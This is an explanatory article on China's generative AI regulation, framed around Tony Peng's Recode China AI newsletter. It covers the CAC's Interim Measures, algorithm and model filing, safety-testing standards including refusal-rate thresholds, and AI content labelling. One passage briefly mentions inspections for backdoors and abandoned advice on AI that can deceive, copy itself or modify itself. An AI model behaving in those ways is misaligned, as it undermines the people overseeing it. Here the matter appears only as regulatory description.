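# Tony Peng on China's generative AI rules and the Cyberspace Administration

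## Tony Peng, his newsletter and the regulator he covers

Tony Peng writes *Recode China AI*, an English-language newsletter on artificial intelligence in China. Companies there must normally take a chatbot through a state review before opening it to the public, and must mark its output as AI-generated. These rules apply to the companies Peng follows, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the rules' lead author and enforces them. The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The law firm DLA Piper, in *China* (2023), called them the first of their kind in Asia.

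### Peng and Recode China AI

Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *Recode China AI*, carries Peng's own short biography. He is a former AI reporter and was once global head of communications at Baidu, China's largest search company. The CAC's decisions matter a good deal to Baidu, whose chatbot, Ernie Bot, was among the first that Chinese regulators cleared for the public, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that August. Someone who has held Peng's job knows how a Chinese technology company presents such news to foreign reporters, but may also be slower than others to criticize his old employer. Readers therefore have reason to keep the job in mind when he writes about Baidu, though it is not evidence of bias.

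The newsletter is weekly and partly free, and the directory counts 187 issues. Many issues from 2023 and 2024 were plain news round-ups titled "Weekly China AI News", followed by the dates of the week. Others are long explainers, such as a June 2025 issue on how Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on more than 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Peng also translates and reports at length on other people's views. In January 2025 he published an English version of the first public interview given by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, from May 2023. Two months later he wrote up a speech in which the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu warned that Chinese AI looks vibrant but is fundamentally chaotic. The opinions in these pieces are the speakers' own, and Peng may not share them.

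The China AI Weekly Digest, which Peng was publishing by the autumn of 2026, needs more care as a source. He states at the top of his 13 September digest, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026), that it is "mostly compiled and drafted by an AI agent", and that he then checks the facts and edits. The agent works from the newsfeed of the China AI Index, a site that aggregates stories from other outlets. That week the feed held 297 stories, 204 of them in Chinese. The digest condenses them into three lead items and short entries under headings such as Models, Funding and Policy, with links to the original reports.

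*DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), the digest of 11 October, repeats the notice. The notice matters because comments that read like a columnist's judgements may be Peng's, or they may be the agent's sentences, which he read and let stand. For example, an entry on a new video model from the Chinese company Shengshu ends with the remark that the advertised improvements "still deserve hands-on testing", and the Policy section opens with the comment that investment restrictions and the security of AI agents had both moved from abstract concerns to concrete cases. Even the choice of stories may not be Peng's, since the October issue lists no "editor picks" among its 132 stories, compared with four in September. Peng says he vouches for the facts in a digest, but a comment in one is weak evidence of his opinion, much weaker than the same comment in a signed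 explainer would be.

Regulation takes up little of his recent writing. None of the twelve posts he published between 20 January and 17 June 2025 has a title about regulation. The CAC published its rules on labelling AI content in mid-March 2025, but that month Peng wrote about Zhu's speech and about Manus, an AI agent from the start-up Monica.im. In February he had reported that Apple's partners for the Chinese version of its AI features included Alibaba and Baidu. On 4 June the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was holding up the launch, a story which the consultancy Trivium China summarised. Peng's two posts that month were on ByteDance and on Huawei's chips. He had covered Apple's plans as news about companies and products, as he does most subjects.

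The same holds for 2026. His posts early that year covered DeepSeek's next model, rival releases from other Chinese laboratories, the departure of the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, and public anxiety about AI. StratNews Global's *China AI Anxiety Reflects the Perils of Breakneck Tech Growth* drew on his writing on that anxiety for the observation that people in China have mostly been optimistic about the technology. The Policy section of the October digest opens with an American fine over an investment in Chinese robotics and a break-in at South Korean banks, neither of which is within the CAC's remit.

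The earlier years are harder to judge. A weekly news round-up would have had good reason to cover the CAC's rules when they appeared, but searches found none of Peng's issues from April, July and August 2023, when the CAC drafted, published and brought into force the Interim Measures. Nobody has checked his issues from January 2023, January and September 2024 or September 2025, or his top-ten list for 2023, for coverage of the rules. So there is no known post of his to cite on the Interim Measures, the filings or the labels, but he may have written one.

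### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC's work on AI grew out of its work on online content. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, put it in charge of internet content nationwide. It is also the working office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, so the same staff serve the government and the Party. Its first AI rules covered the algorithms that decide what people see in a feed. Later rules covered faked faces and voices, then chatbots, which were also new ways for material to reach the public.

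The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, judged the CAC the clear bureaucratic leader in Chinese AI governance up to that point. But the CAC's rules cover only public-facing algorithms and generative AI, and China has separate policies for AI in fields such as medicine and autonomous vehicles (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

The CAC usually acts with other agencies, and six of them signed the Interim Measures with it. Jia and Wang (2023), who published their analysis the day the text came out, list among them the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, and the ministries of education and of science and technology. The police ministry also signed. Some of these bodies exist to promote industry and others to keep order, and Jia and Wang thought the text they agreed on was much more supportive of the technology than observers had expected.

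### Laws, rules and standards

The legal force of a Chinese text on AI depends on who issued it, though English-language news tends to call every such text a "law" or a "regulation". The National People's Congress, the legislature, and its standing committee pass laws. Below these are the administrative regulations of the State Council. Ministries and bodies of similar rank, including the CAC, issue departmental rules, usually titled "provisions" or "measures". A departmental rule may only carry out what a law or a State Council decision already provides for, so it cannot create new duties for citizens or companies on its own. Chinese courts must apply laws and administrative regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, which leaves a judge some room to set aside a rule that conflicts with a higher text. On its own authority, a departmental rule can threaten only a warning, public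 criticism or a limited fine, and heavier penalties must be based on a law.

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule based on statutes the legislature passed for broader purposes, mainly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

Technical standards set out how to do something, such as how to sample training data for illegal content or where in a file to write a label. A mandatory national standard, with the prefix GB, binds everyone it covers. A recommended one, with the prefix GB/T, is not binding by itself, but a regulator can make it close to compulsory by judging applications against it. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, found that the year's most notable developments were in national guidance and voluntary standards. Cities also legislate, and *What to Know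 About China's New AI Regulations* (2023), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that Shenzhen and Shanghai both have regulations to promote their local AI industries.

China was at one point planning a single statute for the whole field. In June 2023 the State Council published a legislative plan that included a draft AI law, and the Asia Society, in *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, expected piecemeal rules from the CAC to fill the space until it arrived. The piecemeal rules have in fact carried the load, and the main ones are these:

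| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | Feeds, rankings and other algorithms that select what users see; the start of algorithm filing |
| 10 January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis | Algorithms that generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public |
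| 29 February 2024 | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (technical document) | How a provider tests training data, outputs and refusals |
| 1 June 2025 | Measures on facial recognition | Collection and use of face data |
| 1 September 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content, with a mandatory standard | Labels that people can see or hear, and labels that machines can read |
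| 27 December 2025 (draft) | Measures on human-like interactive services | AI companions |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | A new article on AI in an existing statute |

The dates for the rules and the amended law are the days they took effect, and the dates for the technical document and the draft are the days they were issued.

The Carnegie Endowment's 2023 paper argued that issuing a series of narrow rules lets officials build up know-how and reuse tools made for earlier rules. Its example was the algorithm registry, which the CAC set up for recommendation feeds and has used again for each later technology. But this approach burdens companies. Arnold & Porter observed that the rules cover different but overlapping sets of applications, and a single app that recommends videos, generates images and answers questions can fall under three of them at once.

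The list of rules is still growing. The draft on human-like services responds to the risks of companion chatbots, and ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* discusses what its drafting reveals about the sometimes contentious relations between the state and large technology companies. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault.

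In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) presents China's regulatory system as an answer to American executives who speak as though AI governance had not yet begun and China would be the last and most difficult participant. She is right that the system exists and is extensive. It is less clear whether it addresses the dangers those executives have in mind, since most of the texts in the table cover what the public sees and hears, and few cover what a powerful model might do by itself.

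### The public-opinion test

That concern with the public also determines which companies must file. The duty falls on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that recurs from one rule to the next. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security used it before the chatbots appeared, in November 2018 rules on security assessments for online services. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live-streaming and any other service that either gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take some particular action. The rules also require a fresh assessment when a service gains a large number of users, or when a new function changes what people can do with it.

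The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms adopted the phrase to define who must file an algorithm, and Article 17 of the Interim Measures later did the same for generative AI. Providers whose services meet the test must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The April 2023 draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated into English in *Translation*, was stricter on this point because its Article 6 placed both duties on everyone who offered generative AI to the public.

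The CAC narrowed the requirement on paper between April and July but gave up little in practice. A general-purpose chatbot will discuss almost any subject with any user, and it is hard to see how its maker could argue that it falls outside the catch-all. Trivium China describes the CAC's requirement as applying to all public-facing generative AI products, which is closer to the April draft than to the wording of Article 17. The condition probably matters most for narrow tools, such as an app that translates menus or cleans up photographs.

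The test sets no numerical threshold for users, computing power or parameters, and it does not consider the model's capability. A bank that runs a very large model only for its own staff is outside the Interim Measures, which cover only services for the public in mainland China, while a modest model inside a popular chat app is clearly within them. The CAC has wide discretion over cases between these two, and a company in doubt has good reason to file. Filing unnecessarily takes time, but if the company wrongly decides that it is exempt, the regulator can order it to suspend the service.

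## The 2023 Interim Measures and the two filing systems

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July. Peng has no known post on either version. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft, with the Chinese original beneath it. The final version is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Three Chinese lawyers, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), attribute the substantial revisions between the two to public feedback.

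### From the draft to the final text

In DigiChina's English translation, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as to public services. On that reading, the rules would have covered a university laboratory training a model for its own experiments. The Chinese sentence is looser and may cover only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final Article 2 clearly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This was probably the most valuable change for the laboratories, since under the Measures they can train and test a model of any size without applying to the CAC.

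The draft also imposed two accuracy duties, and no maker of a language model could have met either. Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate", and Article 7 made providers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, and their training sets are too large for anyone to read. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data and to make outputs more accurate and reliable. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls these rules relatively abstract. Providers can comply with them, but the regulator decides which measures are "effective".

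Several narrower clauses changed as well:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Providers must collect users' real identities (Art. 9) | No clause |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type (Art. 11) | No express ban, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Safeguards for all users (Art. 10) | Safeguards for minors (Art. 10) |
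| Unlawful outputs | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove them, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed period for retraining (Art. 14) |
| Details of training data | Providers supply them when regulators require it (Art. 17) | Providers explain them during inspections, and officials must keep them confidential (Art. 19) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Art. 20) | No fine of its own (Art. 21) |

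*China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cooley, highlights the removal of the real-name and profiling clauses. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, already required identity checks, for example through a mobile phone number, so removing the real-name clause made less difference to users than it might seem.

Dropping the fine mattered even less, because 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) was too small a penalty to affect Baidu or Alibaba. Under Article 21, regulators can still suspend a service, which would be a serious problem for either company, and can still impose the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes.

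The final text does more than the draft to promote the industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) quotes its commitment to give "equal importance to development and security". Other new articles encourage the sharing of computing power, public platforms for training data, and domestic chips and algorithms. These provisions give companies nothing they could claim in court, but they signal to officials that slowing the industry down has drawbacks. The softer duties in the rest of the text suggest that the drafters were serious about promoting the industry.

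### Socialist values and responsibility for outputs

Both versions of Article 4 refer to the core socialist values, a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. The draft required generated content to "reflect" these values. Taken literally, that would have applied even to content unrelated to politics, such as a recipe. The July text instead requires providers and users of the services to uphold the values.

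The list of banned content that follows matters more in practice. It covers incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. In the final text, the CAC dropped a ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order". It also changed "false information" to "false and harmful information", so a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong is less likely to break the rules. But it added bans on content that endangers national security and interests or damages the national image.

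The provider is responsible for what its model generates. Article 5 of the draft made it responsible as the content's producer. Article 9 of the final text keeps this responsibility, using the terms of the CAC's earlier rules on online content, which distinguish those who produce material from the platforms that carry it. A forum can argue that a user wrote an offending post, but a chatbot company would find it hard to defend itself by saying that its model wrote the text, even if a user deliberately prompted it. This responsibility is to the regulator. In a civil suit, the provider is liable only if it was at fault, according to the Supreme People's Court opinion that Yablonskaya describes.

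Users also have duties, and if one uses the service to break the law, Article 14 requires the provider to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep a record and report the case.

### Algorithm filing and model filing

Article 17, the source of the security assessment and the algorithm filing, does not mention a model filing. The CAC developed that procedure out of the security assessment, and the article gives little indication of how it works. The draft more plainly required a company to submit its assessment to the CAC, and to file its algorithm, before serving the public. The July text omits the word "before" and requires companies only to "carry out" an assessment under the relevant state provisions. In practice, a company cannot assess itself, launch and do the paperwork later, although a lawyer reading only Article 17 might conclude that it could.

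Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as "dual filing". The two procedures compare as follows:

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis or generative services that meet the public-opinion test | Providers of generative AI services that meet the test, unless they only call a filed model |
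| What they submit | The type and use of the algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication | The security assessment report, with the user agreement, annotation rules, keyword list and test questions |
| Who reviews it | The central CAC | The provincial CAC office, then the central CAC |
| May the service launch first? | Yes under the 2022 rules, which allow ten working days after launch | No, in practice |

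The Asia Society traces the 2022 rules behind algorithm filing to public anger over price discrimination by online shops and the pressure algorithms put on delivery workers. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* explains that the rules' ten-day grace period for filing is little help to a chatbot with a mobile app, because app stores must check that the filing is complete before they list the app.

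The algorithm registry has many more entries than the model filing list. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* (2025) found 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in the algorithm registry as of April 2025. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported 346 services on the model filing list at the end of March. An article that uses the larger number as a count of approved chatbots therefore overstates the total by a factor of more than ten.

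Such mistakes are easy to make, partly because Chinese uses one word, *bei'an*, for both procedures. It means putting something on record, so "filing" is a fair translation. English writers often call the algorithm procedure "registration", but that is also the natural translation of *dengji*, a lighter process for apps that run on someone else's filed model. Article 17 does not use the word "approval", though the word describes quite well what a company waits for in a model filing. TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) conflates the two procedures when it reports that Baidu received permission to open Ernie Bot "having filed details of its algorithms with the government". Filing an algorithm does not by itself bring permission to launch. It is unknown which of these words Peng prefers.

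Scholars also disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* presents two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators in practice began to treat registration more like a licensing regime. They may have different companies in mind, since a business that calls an already filed model only has to complete a local formality, while one with its own model has to satisfy officials first. Sheehan's description seems more accurate for companies with their own models. The CAC also has a legal reason to keep calling the procedure a filing, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let a ministry create a licence by departmental rule.

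### A public chatbot, from security assessment to listing

The current standard for the security assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated both into English, the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) and the earlier document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The standard is only recommended, but its introduction states that it supports filing, registration and testing, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it.

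Suppose a start-up has trained its own language model and wants to offer a text chatbot, in Chinese and English, to anyone in mainland China. It must sample each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. It needs licences or contracts for data from others, collection records for data it gathered itself, and consent for personal information. It may not collect web pages whose owners have barred crawlers.

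The start-up then filters everything and checks the result in two ways. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can include up to 160 bad ones. Software screens at least a tenth of the collection, and 98% of the items it screens must be clean.

The start-up next tests its model's outputs. An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The start-up writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them in both languages. Each of the 17 risks under socialist values and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870.

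At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold is stricter than it may look, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the standard counts the model's output before any further processing. A company therefore cannot reach 90% by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail. TC260-003 had companies judge the answers in three ways, using people, keywords and a classification model, with at least 1,000 questions for each.

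A model could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so the start-up also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The questions to answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Under TC260-003, the company drew at least 300 questions from each bank. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones, which allowed 15 mistakes in each set of 300. The body of the 2025 standard gives no percentages, only the principle that a model should refuse questions that are plainly extreme or plainly meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. A prudent applicant would still aim to meet the 95% and 5% thresholds. Since a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss Chinese politics, the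 start-up has to train it to give answers on the subject that officials will accept.

The standard also covers the service around the model. Users must have an easy way to stop the company from training on what they type, and the standard suggests that they should be able to reach it within four clicks. The company needs a channel for complaints, staff to monitor outputs and a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

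Under TC260-003, the start-up could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It marked each provision as met, not met or not applicable. If it did the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality signed the report. An unmet provision did not necessarily end the application, because the start-up could show that another measure achieved the same effect or explain how it planned to comply later.

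The report and its attachments go to the provincial CAC office, whose officials can test the model with their own questions, and then to the CAC in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the usual wait at two to five months. In the meantime, the start-up can file its algorithm. After the start-up clears both procedures, the CAC adds the chatbot to its public list and the start-up can open it to everyone. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), the start-up must prominently display the model's name and filing number. It must also label what the chatbot generates.

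After launch, the start-up should update its keywords every week and its test questions every month, and it must repeat the assessment in-house after an important update to the model. The CAC's list does not record such updates, as ChinaTalk notes, so one filed name may cover several generations of a model.

### What changed between the two standards

The 2025 standard keeps most of the thresholds from 2024. The 4,000-item check now applies separately to each type of data, such as text or images, rather than to the collection as a whole, as in TC260-003. The new standard adds inspections for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. Providers now set and announce their own limit on a user's forbidden inputs, whereas TC260-003 called for measures such as suspension after three in a row or five in a day.

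The body of the text no longer includes some requirements. One made companies assess the supply of their chips and software. Another passage urged providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. TC260-003 had no test for any of these dangers and did not list them among its 31 risks, so the passage was only advice. Even so, removing it makes the assessment focus more narrowly on content.

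CSET doubts that regulators can fully enforce the stricter parts of the new standard, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies replace their models. Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek also helped draft the second.

### Filed models and business clients

The start-up has much less to do if it has no model of its own and only calls one that another company has already filed. It can then use the lighter registration, which is open to applications that "directly use" a filed model's capabilities, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a firm that sells help with the process. The local or provincial office handles the case and issues an online launch number. The start-up is still a provider under the Measures, so it is responsible for what the chatbot generates, and nothing in Article 17 excuses it from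 algorithm filing. It is less clear whether a company that retrains the borrowed model on its own data can use the lighter registration, because it may no longer be using that model "directly".

An app built on an unfiled foreign model cannot use this route. TC260-003 required any company that built on another's foundation model to use a filed one. The body of the 2025 standard does not repeat the clause, but registration still depends on having a filed model. By February 2023, before the Measures took effect, the authorities had already told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer, Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

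Whether the Measures apply to a company that sells only to businesses depends on how its clients use the model. If a bank uses it only among its own staff, the Measures cover neither the bank nor its supplier. If the bank puts the model into an app for its customers, it is offering a public service and will need a model that it can register. The supplier may then have to file as well, since Article 22 counts companies that provide generative AI through a programming interface as providers. Even where the law is unclear, a supplier without a filing number will struggle to sell to any client with a public product.

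## Deep synthesis rules and the labelling of AI content

A chatbot company's duty to label its output predates the Interim Measures. It comes from the deep synthesis provisions, which the CAC issued with the ministries of industry and public security on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The labelling rules of 2025 specified what labels must look like and what information files must contain. Peng is not known to have posted about either set of rules.

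### What counts as deep synthesis

Article 23 of the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) defines deep synthesis as technology, such as deep learning and virtual reality, that uses generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information. It lists six kinds of deep synthesis: text, voices, other audio such as music, faces and bodies in pictures, everything else in pictures, and digital characters or virtual scenes.

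The definition of deep synthesis covers editing as well as generating content, and its examples include restoring images and reconstructing objects in 3D. An app that repairs old photographs may therefore fall under the deep synthesis provisions even if it isn't considered a generative AI service. Public chatbots, image generators and voice cloners fall under both these provisions and the 2023 generative AI rules, and the provisions probably cover nearly all other generative services too. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the two texts overlap substantially on content moderation, cybersecurity and algorithms. For services already under the deep synthesis provisions, the 2023 rules mainly added closer control of the model itself, through its training data and the model filing.

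The provisions divide responsibility among providers, technical supporters and users. A provider runs the service and must verify users' identities, review both what they enter and what comes out, correct rumours that people make with the service, and label the output. A technical supporter supplies the model or tool behind someone else's service. Both must keep their training data secure, review their algorithms regularly, and carry out a security assessment if their tools can alter faces or voices. They also have filing duties and must prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Users may not make illegal content or fake news, and nobody may remove the labels.

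Article 17 requires a visible label only where a service "might cause confusion or mislead the public". It lists conversation and writing tools, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or "significantly" alters content. Providers of other deep synthesis services need only offer users a way to add a label. Article 16 separately requires providers to mark everything their services produce or edit, in a way that does not interfere with use. The provisions did not specify a size, wording or file format for either kind of label.

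### The 2024 draft and the final rules

On 14 September 2024 the CAC published a draft of more detailed labelling rules and, according to CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*, a draft mandatory standard. The draft rules required users to label their AI-generated posts and banned anyone from removing a label "maliciously". TechNode's *China drafts national law on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, already required its creators to label such material. Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) found very little change between the draft and the final text of 14 March 2025. Companies had until 1 September to comply.

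The final Labelling Measures have a low legal rank. The CAC calls them a "normative document" in the Chinese version of its Q&A, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. A normative document ranks one step below a departmental rule and cannot create penalties, so Article 13 leaves punishment to other laws and rules. The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, is binding. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes it as China's first mandatory national standard on AI.

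### Explicit and implicit labels

An explicit label normally has to include "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "generated" or "synthesised". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a translation of the standard, gives these requirements:

| Medium | Form of label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a superscript "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Legible font and colour |
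| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Height of 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or "AI" in Morse code (short, long, short, short) | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Height of 5% of the shortest side, for two seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Height of 5% of the shortest side |
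| Chat window or other interface | Words that stay on the screen | Beside the content, or at the top, at the bottom or in the background | Legible font and colour |

On a video 1,080 pixels high, the label's lettering must be at least 54 pixels tall. But labels later in the video are optional, so a viewer who starts watching after the first two seconds may depend on a notice beside the player. Some formats have stricter rules. Since 1 September 2026, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas, serials with very short episodes, have had to label every episode prominently, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

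The implicit label is a field called "AIGC" in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. The field records:

- whether the content is AI-generated (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3)
- the name or code of the service that generated it, and the number which that service gave it
- the name or code of the platform that distributed it, and that platform's own number for it
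- optional security data, such as a digital signature

Every file from a covered service needs this field, even when the law does not require a visible label. Digital watermarks, which hide a signal in the picture or sound itself, and hidden marks within text are optional. The CAC explained that both were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

### One video from generation to posting

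When someone uses a Chinese video generator to make a clip of a flooded street, for example, the generator writes "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frame. In the metadata, it enters the value 1, its own code and a number for the clip. For now, it also repeats the code and number in the fields meant for a platform. The downloaded file must contain both the visible label and the metadata label. If the user posts the clip on Douyin, they must also declare that it is AI-generated, using a function that Douyin has to provide.

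Douyin then checks the metadata. If it finds the label, it places a notice beside the video saying that the content is AI-generated, and enters its own name and number in the platform fields. If someone later reposts the file on Weibo, Weibo's details replace Douyin's. The file then identifies the generator and the latest platform, but not any platforms in between. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau. Yu says the rules don't require a complete history because it would be more expensive to store and process.

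The notice is weaker when the metadata is missing:

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but a declaration by the uploader | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

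Accounts differ on whether the rules require a platform to look for unlabelled AI content. OCPL describes active detection as a duty. Yu writes that detection is not mandatory, and Article 6 supports him. It requires a platform to check the metadata, but not to mark suspected content until it has detected something. A platform that did not look would still be taking a risk, because the CAC often presses platforms to improve their detection systems.

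### Hard cases

Whether an AI-edited photograph needs a visible label depends largely on the word "significantly". Brightening a portrait probably does not require a label, while swapping the face clearly does. Removing a stranger from the background falls between the two, and neither the provisions nor the standard explains how to measure significance. The metadata does not settle the question either, because its three values record how certain it is that AI was involved, and none means "partly". A genuine photograph with one altered corner could get the same notice as a wholly invented scene. Detection is also much less reliable for partly edited photographs. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% on real images partly edited with AI.

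A screenshot or a change of format can remove metadata, even when nobody intends to deceive. The platform must then rely on the uploader's honesty, a surviving visible label or its own detection software. If all three fail, the video appears without a notice. The ban on malicious removal applies to people who strip labels deliberately, but it does not restore the lost metadata. A digital signature in the metadata can reveal tampering, but it is lost if the whole field is removed.

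Users can also ask for a file without a visible label. Article 9 of the Labelling Measures permits this if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record, including who received the file, for at least six months. The implicit label must stay in the file, and the user must declare and label the content before publishing it. The rules do not prohibit charging for this option, and some companies do. OCPL found that Dreamina, a ByteDance image and video generator, watermarked output for free users but not for paying subscribers, whereas Dramart, another ByteDance service, explained the legal requirements to users who chose unmarked output. Charging for unmarked files gives free users a reason to remove the watermark themselves.

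The gap is wider for a model that someone downloads and runs at home. GB 45438-2025 defines a provider as a person or organisation that offers generation services to the public, so a private user does not have to label a file when creating it. That duty begins when the user posts the file, and the platform may have no metadata to check. A company that puts the same model behind a public website is a provider and must add both labels. The rules are less clear about the laboratory that released the weights. It might count as a technical supporter of that website, but the Labelling Measures place the labelling duty on the service provider.

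### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC mainly pursues companies, such as AI providers, platforms and app stores, often through its *Qinglang* ("clean and bright") campaigns. The police punish individuals who spread falsehoods, whether or not a label is missing. In March 2025, before the labelling rules took effect, they detained a man for eight days over an AI-written story about a celebrity's gambling losses. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes several AI-related cases among 14 that the police published that August. In one, a man had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video was AI-generated. Labels do little to counter that kind of lie, because so much AI content is unlabelled that a missing label does not prove a video is real.

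Yu's article gives the largest figures on compliance. In the first four months of the rules, major generators including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen labelled more than 150 billion items and supplied over a billion labelled files. The 150 billion items include text, so many are probably chatbot answers that nobody posted. Over the same period, social platforms added notices to more than 220 million items, or about 1.8 million a day. OCPL puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day, but without knowing how many are AI-generated, nobody can tell what share of the items that needed notices received them.

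Penalties for missing labels became more prominent in 2026. On 12 February the CAC published cases against several platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert. A headline listed beside 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 13,421 in a drive against false information without AI labels. These accounts had posted content that was both false and unlabelled, so the figure does not isolate labelling offences.

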